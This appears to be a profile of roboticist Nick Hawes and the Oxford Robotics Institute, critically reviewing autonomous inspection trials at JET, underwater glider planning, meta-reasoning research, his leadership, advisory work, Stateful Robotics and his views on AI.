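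Staniaszek and colleagues reported that the average time between serious or fatal interventions rose from 78 hours to 140. The second figure is right, but 13 interventions in 49 days is one about every 90 hours, not 78, so the improvement was probably smaller than they reported. The improvement is also uncertain, because six interventions in 35 days would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 64 to 380 hours, even if they occurred independently. The interventions tended to come in clusters, which makes the estimate even less certain.

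A long trial is much more useful for finding faults than for measuring how rare they are. At the test facility, the computer slowed down as it heated up, eventually making the robot lose track of its position. The team thought a short test might never have revealed the problem. At JET, all five fatal interventions came from a monitoring program that sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected. Building work near the reactor made operators reconnect often to change the timetable, which exposed the fault. The team suspected that the same fault had also caused three of the four fatal interventions at the test facility.

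UKAEA's Robert Skilton told The Engineer, in *Autonomous robot deployed for first time in fusion facility*, that the project aimed to "validate the reliability of autonomous robotic technology". Thirty-five days at one site is a start towards that aim. On the normal timetable, a 15-day period without serious trouble contains only about ten hours of missions. If a dangerous fault occurred in 3% of missions, there would be about an 8% chance of not seeing it in 81 missions. Fixing a bug also changes the system, so part of the record comes from software that the robot no longer runs.

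The robot did collect useful data during the trial. It photographed the same electronics board from the same spot throughout, and the board's position in the images varied on average by less than 5% of the image width horizontally and by a similar proportion vertically. It also took a series of thermal images of one reactor component as it cooled over 24 hours, which an operator could otherwise have seen only with a fixed instrument or a visit. UKAEA and the ORI describe the trial as the first use of a fully autonomous mobile robot in a fusion facility.

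There is much less evidence about AutoInspect at Sellafield, the nuclear site in Cumbria. In spring 2022 it ran at Calder Hall, a closed nuclear power station there. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *AutoInspect* calls this the site's first demonstration of autonomous robot inspection, but gives no duration or success rate. The longer article by Staniaszek and colleagues lists a decommissioned nuclear power plant among the early test sites but reports no results for it. It also says that before 2023 the team didn't expect the system to run for more than several hours at a time. UKAEA had supported a separate three-day trial at Sellafield in 2021, according to the UK government page *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*

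The software has also worked on other robots. In the summer of 2024, a wheeled robot used its planning component to monitor experimental grassland at Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Over six weeks, it drove more than 14 km in 33 hours of autonomous operation. It navigated by matching camera images to routes it had already driven, without an overall map, so the trial showed that the planner could work without Fallon's mapping system.

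In June 2026 the ORI and UKAEA won the Collaboration for Innovation Award, one of Oxford's Vice-Chancellor's Awards, for AutoInspect. In the ORI's *AutoInspect project wins Vice-Chancellor’s Award celebrating innovation and collaboration* (2026), Hawes included "mission planning under uncertainty" among the research that the system brings together. The published accounts describe planning at JET differently, though his description may be true of the project as a whole.

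### From Loch Ness to the North Sea

The lab has tested planning under uncertainty more directly underwater. It had put a planner on an underwater vehicle by 2023, when Robohub listed one "harvesting data from a sensor network" among its recent highlights. The trial was probably at Loch Ness, which the student newspaper Cherwell (2023) named among the ORI's field sites. These brief mentions don't show how long the vehicle ran or how well it performed.

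The work on gliders is far better documented. An underwater glider moves without a propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn some of the sinking and rising into forward motion. It surfaces every few hours, sends its data by satellite and waits five to ten minutes for instructions. Human pilots can't attend to every surfacing for months on end, so they usually set a distant target and let the glider head straight for it, even if a current is pushing it sideways.

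*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) models each dive as one step of an MDP. The state is the glider's position and the time, the action is a direction relative to the target, and the cost is the length of the dive. The outcome is where the glider surfaces, which depends on currents that nobody can forecast exactly.

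The glider could surface anywhere, so the planner can't list all the states as it would for a building and uses a simulator instead. The simulator moves a virtual glider through the forecast currents and adds random errors to the currents and the steering. The team set the size of these errors using records of earlier dives. At each surfacing, the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of sequences of dives and tries directions more often if they have done well so far. It runs eight searches in parallel and takes a majority vote.

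The team gave the system control gradually. At first it sent its instructions to a folder for pilots to check, then pilots passed on the approved ones by hand, and later the system controlled a glider during working hours only. In 2025 it had full control of one glider that collected data for Met Office forecasts and two near a floating wind farm off Scotland. The three gliders made 640 dives and covered 1,045 km in 91 glider-days. Darvariu and colleagues describe these as the longest fully autonomous glider campaigns in the literature.

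The team tested whether planning helped by comparing it with heading straight for the target. Each glider travelled back and forth between two points, and the table shows the averages per crossing.

| Glider | Time, straight | Time, planned | Distance, straight | Distance, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | 23.1 h | 22.7 h | 22.6 km | 20.5 km |
| Wind farm, north | 40.4 h | 28.9 h | 49.1 km | 38.4 km |
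| Wind farm, south | 21.4 h | 26.8 h | 29.3 km | 33.0 km |

The only statistically significant difference was that the Met Office glider's path was about 9% shorter with the planner (p = 0.041). With several measures on three gliders, one result at that level could easily be chance. Darvariu and colleagues call the southern glider's results "slightly worse", but its crossings took a quarter longer with the planner. At the wind farm, the team used each method for weeks at a time before they began to alternate them, so changes in the weather may explain some of the differences, for or against the planner.

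The planner did better in simulation, where it reduced the average crossing time in all nine scenarios. The team ran each scenario 1,000 times with each method. The average reduction was about 2% for the Met Office glider, which faced weak currents, and 9 to 10% at the wind farm. But the simulations used the same model of the sea as the planner, and every instruction reached the glider. At sea, the gliders surfaced on average 1.1 to 1.6 km from the position the simulator predicted, and the targets had a radius of only 1 or 2 km. About 11% of transmissions had failed in earlier trials, so the planner always sent some spare waypoints. A failed transmission can still do more harm to a planned route than to a straight one, because a glider steering to one side to allow for a current may keep doing so after the current has changed.

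Strong tides also made it hard to keep the gliders in place. The northern one surfaced outside its safety area 27 times, about a fifth of its surfacings. Each time, the system abandoned the plan and sent it back towards the centre. The comparison of crossing times leaves out crossings interrupted by an upgrade or an aborted dive, so it measures efficiency rather than reliability. The gliders could work for weeks with pilots mostly monitoring them, which is better evidence of reliability.

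### Learning when to stop deliberating

The planner from Hawes's PhD could stop at any moment, but something else had to decide when. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a second program to make that decision. In their example, a robot crossing a radioactive area may choose a bad route if it plans too briefly, but it absorbs radiation while it stands still to plan.

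The second program repeatedly chooses between letting the planner run for another short period and having the robot take the next action in the best policy found so far. Each option has a downside that depends on where the robot is. The choice is therefore itself an MDP, whose states include the robot's situation and the planner's progress. That MDP can't be solved exactly in time to be useful, because its states would have to cover everything in the planner's memory. Budd and colleagues replaced the memory with a few summary figures and trained the program by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on 10,000 randomly generated problems.

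They then tested it on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated worlds. They measured each method's excess cost over a perfect policy that took no time to find. In the radioactive world, an earlier method that looked only one planning step ahead had 2.4 times the excess cost of the new one, and a method that did all its planning at the start had 2.9 times as much. In one run, the robot planned briefly where it started, moved to a spot with little radiation and planned for longer there. It then stopped to plan only once more in an 80-step journey.

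The other world was a racetrack where an obstacle might block the nearer of two finish lines. The new method roughly followed the sensible approach, which is to make a simple plan for the nearer line and work out the longer route only if the obstacle is there. The one-step method had 37% more excess cost than the new method, and the method that planned only at the start had 30% more. A planner with a fixed ratio of planning to acting had at least 51% more at any ratio.

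These are clear gains, but the tests used small grid worlds, and the planner had an accurate model of everything except whether the obstacle was there. The second program also can't make the planner send the robot somewhere safe to plan, and can only use such a place if the robot's route happens to pass through it. Gliders would be a natural next test, since they can receive a new plan only at the surface. Darvariu and colleagues suggest limiting the planning time for gliders in a similar way, which would leave more time to transmit the instructions.

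## Directing the Oxford Robotics Institute, advising government and speaking in public

GOALS is one of several research groups in the ORI, which grew out of a single group that existed in 2003 and became an institute in 2016. By 2023 it had 100 people in seven groups, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Robotics Institute wins prestigious Queen’s Anniversary Prize*. A more recent staff list from the institute has ten principal investigators, the academics who lead the research, under nine group names. They work on flying, driving, grasping and touch as well as planning.

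Each group has its own researchers, but some students also belong to a second group or another department. One doctoral student in GOALS, which plans routes for underwater gliders, also belongs to physical oceanography in Earth Sciences. The ORI also employs software engineers, a design engineer, a technician and a trials manager, who aren't listed under any one group. The citation in the Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Oxford* credits the institute's advances to this mix of academics and professional engineers, who share a building, hardware and software. They build a system, try it in the field and bring back new problems to work on. AutoInspect, for example, needed mapping from one group and mission planning from another.

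Hawes has directed the institute since 2022 and still runs GOALS. The other professors lead their own groups, so he presumably has more say over shared staff and space than over their research. The most visible part of the job is representing the institute. The University of Oxford's *Oxford’s Chancellor visits Oxford Robotics Institute to explore cutting-edge research* records that Hawes was among those who met Lord Hague, then the new Chancellor, during his tour of the ORI. In the University's *Fire and Wire Episode 7*, a podcast presented by the Vice-Chancellor, Hawes discussed the institute's future and the difficulty of recruiting people to robotics.

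### A prize for the institute

In 2023 the ORI won a Queen's Anniversary Prize, the highest national honour open to British universities and further education colleges. Every two years the Royal Anniversary Trust, a charity, reviews the entries, and the monarch grants the prizes on the prime minister's advice. Oxford was one of 22 winners from more than a hundred entries.

The prize recognised twenty years of work. The university's list of achievements includes RobotCar, the first autonomous vehicle allowed on public roads in the UK, and navigation technology for the European Space Agency's Rosalind Franklin rover. It also includes more than 380 field trials, 900 papers and £40 million in research funding. Hawes arrived in 2017 and had been director for less than two years when the ORI won, so other people did much of this work. His lab contributed, since the field trials included some at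 Loch Ness and around the JET reactor. Champions Speakers calls him "instrumental" in the win, which may be true of the institute's bid but overstates his part in the research behind it. Hawes credited the ORI's researchers and staff.

The institute celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2026, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford Robotics Institute celebrates ten years* (2026) reported in October. In September, Hawes gave former students a lecture on the institute's history, listed in the University of Oxford's *Jenkin lecture and Alumni Weekend 2026*. The lecture covered topics from automating a car for the Shell Eco-marathon, a fuel-efficiency contest, to four-legged robots at nuclear sites.

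### Talking to the public

Hawes's main personal honour came in 2013, when the British Science Festival chose him to give its Lord Kelvin Award Lecture, which goes to an active researcher who is outstanding at speaking to a general audience. He had taken up public engagement three years earlier, after a training event at the Cheltenham Science Festival, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Nick Hawes*. He has also appeared on the BBC programmes *Horizon* and *The One Show*.

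In March 2021 Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division made Hawes its Academic Champion for Public Engagement with Research. He was the second person to hold the post, which the division had created in 2017. His job was to refresh the division's public engagement strategy and make it easier for scientists to take part. He told the University of Oxford at the time that he wanted to remove the barriers facing "our amazing, but perpetually overloaded, researchers".

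He can be frank about failure when he explains his work. In Oxford Sparks' *How do you create autonomous robots that can investigate under the sea?* (2022), he described HUDSON, a project that sent a small underwater vehicle to collect data from sensors in Loch Ness. The vehicle also used the sensors' sound signals to help work out where it was. With a limited battery, it had to choose between visiting the sensors with the most valuable data and staying near enough to others to avoid getting lost. His group modelled the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP).

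On the first trip, a sharp temperature difference in the water disrupted the signals. Hawes said the team spent a week "sending the robot off and not getting the robot back". They returned in the autumn, when the planner collected more data in less time than a mission scripted by hand. He gave no figures for the improvement.

Champions Speakers also lists Hawes as a group leader for AI and robotics at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, but gives no dates. Cyber Security Speakers, another agency, calls him a former group leader there. His University of Oxford biography doesn't mention the post, so the agencies are the only sources for it.

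### Advising government

Hawes joined the UK government's Robotics Advisory Group as one of its first members. The University of Oxford's *Information Engineering* dates the announcement to 18 March 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the group to advise on policy for robots and autonomous systems, including the government's own robotics programmes. Members may write papers, carry out research and consult others in the field.

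DSIT's *Robotics Advisory Group* describes the group as informal. The group expects to meet about four times a year, and members serve for one to three years. Ministers may attend, but the terms of reference give the group no power to spend money or make rules. Hawes is one of 18 members. A DSIT official and Jenny Read of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, co-chair the group. The vice-chair comes from Oxa, the self-driving vehicle company that grew out of the ORI's early research, and another member comes from UKAEA, which hosted the AutoInspect trials.

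A group like this can tell officials what robots can do and what holds companies back. It is less suited to judging how much public money robotics deserves, because many of its members work for organisations that could benefit. Hawes also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a robotics company, though the membership list gives only his university post. Such interests are common on a body that is meant to include industry.

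### Stateful Robotics

Hawes founded Stateful Robotics, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, with Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, David Parker and Bruno Lacerda, and is its Chief Scientist. Lloyd-Jukes, the chief executive, previously ran Latent Logic, an Oxford spin-out that Alphabet's self-driving car company Waymo bought in 2019. In March 2026 Stateful announced $4.8 million in pre-seed funding, the earliest stage of investment. Amadeus Capital Partners and Oxford Science Enterprises led the round.

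Amadeus Capital Partners' *Stateful Robotics raises $4.8m to bring long-horizon intelligence to robotics* (2026) sets out the technical argument, which therefore comes from the company and its investors. Foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data, have made robots much better at recognising what is around them. But a foundation model doesn't by itself keep a record of what happened at a particular site yesterday or which routes there usually fail. If deliveries block a warehouse aisle most mornings, a robot without such a record may try the aisle every morning and have to turn back. Stateful's software keeps a model of the site, the tasks and the robots' past performance, updates it as they work, and uses it to plan missions. Several robots can share the model, and people can be part of the team.

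The idea resembles the log of journeys that the STRANDS robots used to choose their routes. Hawes, Parker and Lacerda published their first planning method together in 2014, when Hawes was still at Birmingham, although the announcement refers to "decade-long research at Oxford". The Oxford Robotics Institute says that Stateful and another spin-out, the 3D-scanning company NavLive, have commercialised technology from the AutoInspect project.

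Robots clearly need some record of the past, but it is less clear that they need Stateful's kind. A developer could instead keep written notes about a site and feed them to a foundation model before each decision. A planner can calculate with an explicit model, for instance to find the route most likely to succeed at nine in the morning. Notes, however, are easier to set up and can record events that nobody thought to include in the model. A fair test would run both on the same site for several months. The announcement says that pilot customers in infrastructure and logistics already use the product, but it doesn't name them or report how often their robots succeed.

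### What he has said about AI and robots

Hawes has been sceptical about general-purpose machines for most of his career. In a University of Birmingham podcast (2011), he said that "it's not really possible to build these generally intelligent machines" and predicted robots that would each do one thing well. He also thought robots would become more common within five to ten years, perhaps in workplaces before homes. In the University of Birmingham's *The reality of robots in everyday life*, an undated article from his years as a Senior Lecturer, he called humanoids with human-like intelligence a "science fiction dream". At a talk in London in June 2024, he called artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at almost any mental task, "nonsense". Wodecki (2024) reports the remark in *Robots as a Data Source* but does not give Hawes's reasons for it.

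At the same event he said that industrial companies were considering autonomous robots but mostly wanted a person who could take over. He was more optimistic in *Oxford Robotics Institute director discusses the truth about AI and robotics* (Ali, 2025), an interview by an employee of the Champions Speakers agency. He said that autonomy in robots was "becoming closer to being business as usual", with logistics leading and inspection following. The interview appeared in September 2025, but the agency says that it spoke to him about the same subjects in August 2024, so some of his answers may date from then.

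Hawes said that businesses should not be looking at humanoid robots yet unless they wanted to take risks, though he thought there might be some uses within five to ten years. Carmakers have already tried humanoids in their factories, so his timetable may prove cautious. His advice to buyers still looks reasonable, because a robot that does well in a trial can still cause problems for its buyer. A humanoid that handled 500 parts in a shift and got 98% of them right would still fail ten times, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

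His remarks about coordination have dated more quickly. He told Ali that AI was still largely "single-shot", producing one image or holding one conversation, and that few systems could complete a series of separate tasks to reach a goal, such as booking a holiday or arranging a delivery. That is no longer true of AI in general. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning the work, writing and testing code, and fixing what fails.

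It still has some merit, because success in software doesn't transfer easily to robots. A software agent can usually undo a mistake and try again, while a robot that gets stuck in a doorway may not get another try. Hawes's research and his company both deal with this harder case.

In the interview, he was most worried about AI's energy use. "Anyone using AI is really contributing to the climate crisis," he said, adding that people tend to overlook the electricity needed to train and run the models. He didn't give figures or compare AI with other uses of electricity, so his remark doesn't show how much harm AI does, though it is a reason to measure AI's consumption. He also mentioned unsettled copyright law as a risk for businesses, and thought developers were getting better at dealing with false or unpredictable output.

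Hawes described AI and robots as "software and hardware tools" and warned against giving them "identities that are irrelevant". While at Birmingham, he had made a similar point in the British Council's *Robots for human environments*, calling robots "really tools" whose form should follow their function. He accepted, though, that some human-like movement makes people more comfortable around them.

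He doesn't appear to have published a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it. His closest comment in the 2011 podcast was a light remark that robots were "not going to rule over us yet". His TEDx talk had the joking title "I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords". SpeakOut, another agency, lists AI safety among his subjects but quotes no view of his on it. When the University of Oxford asked him for the biggest opportunity or challenge in AI, he said that autonomous machines were only just entering the real world in large numbers, and that researchers needed to find out what situations the machines would meet there and how they could adapt.
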